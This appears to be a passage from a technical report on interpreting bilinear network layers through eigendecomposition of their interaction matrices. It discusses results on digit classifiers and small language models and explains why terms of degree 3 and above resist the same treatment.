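Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1 and real eigenvalues λ_i such that

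xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

These λ_i are unrelated to the scaling factor λ. For the hidden unit from the start of the report, the decomposition is approximately

3x_1² + 5x_1x_2 − 2x_2² = 4.04(0.92x_1 + 0.38x_2)² − 3.04(0.38x_1 − 0.92x_2)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, because no term multiplies the input's components along two different eigenvectors. Keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values gives the best approximation in the matrix norm for that number of eigenvectors. The error for an input x is at most |x|² times the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues.

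Pearce and colleagues applied this to classifiers of handwritten digits with one bilinear layer. In an earlier paper, they kept only 10 of up to 300 eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues looked like whole digits or pen strokes when displayed as images. They later found that the top eigenvectors of networks from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

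Negative eigenvalues can determine which class the network chooses. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 least. An approximation that kept only the positive eigenvectors could have misclassified this image.

The language-model results are less direct. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then decomposed the interaction matrix for each feature. One feature in the six-layer TinyStories model responded to negated sentiment, as in "not good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign describe a product, since (s + n)² − (s − n)² = 4sn, where s is sentiment and n is negation.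 Either one alone therefore has little effect, but together they activate the feature. An approximation from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, and of 0.76 over inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example.

They also tested many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, and leaving out inputs where the feature was inactive hides false alarms.

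The results also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so the apparent simplicity comes partly from the choice of features. These matrices also describe one layer's response to the residual stream, which already contains higher-degree terms in the original input, so they are not the degree-2 component of the whole network.

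Eigenvectors do not always correspond to separate concepts. They must be perpendicular, while meaningful features need not be. Squaring also makes v and −v equivalent, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns. If two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair in the same plane works, and only the plane is meaningful. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar pattern for autoencoders with quadratic features, which found a stable overall subspace but inconsistent individual components.

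### Why degree 3 and above are harder

A general cubic has too many coefficients to be written as a sum of cubes along perpendicular directions. In n dimensions, specifying n perpendicular directions takes n(n − 1)/2 numbers, and their weights take another n. The total, n(n + 1)/2, equals the number of coefficients in a quadratic, but a cubic has n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. For n = 512, a cubic has 22.5 million coefficients, while the directions and weights provide only 131,328 numbers.

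Directions that are not perpendicular can represent any cubic, but they lose other advantages of eigenvectors. The cubic term from the two-layer example needs three cubes:

2ab² = ((a + b)³ + (a − b)³ − 2a³)/3

A combination of two cubes can come as close as we like to 2ab² without ever equalling it. For example, 66.7(b + 0.01a)³ − 66.7b³ is approximately 2ab² + 0.02a²b. Making the second term smaller requires larger coefficients that nearly cancel, so there is no best approximation with two cubes. This cannot happen with a quadratic, where dropping the smallest eigenvalues always gives the best approximation with fewer terms.

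The number of coefficients also grows exponentially with degree. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a review of networks that multiply features together, describes the CP decomposition as one way to reduce this number. The decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of products of vectors, much like the sum of cubes above.

The path structure offers another way to read a cubic term, one layer at a time. For a chosen output direction, let λ_i and v_i be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of layer 2's interaction matrix. Then decompose layer 1's output along each v_i in the same way, with eigenvalues μ_ij and eigenvectors w_ij. The contribution of 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)) is

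2 Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_ij (v_i · x)(w_ij · x)²

For vectors of 512 numbers, this sum has up to 262,144 terms for each output and each pair of layers. Keeping ten eigenvectors at each step would leave 100 terms. But choosing those with the largest eigenvalues at each step does not necessarily give the best approximation of the whole cubic. ODT ranks directions across the whole network, but it keeps all the polynomial degrees.
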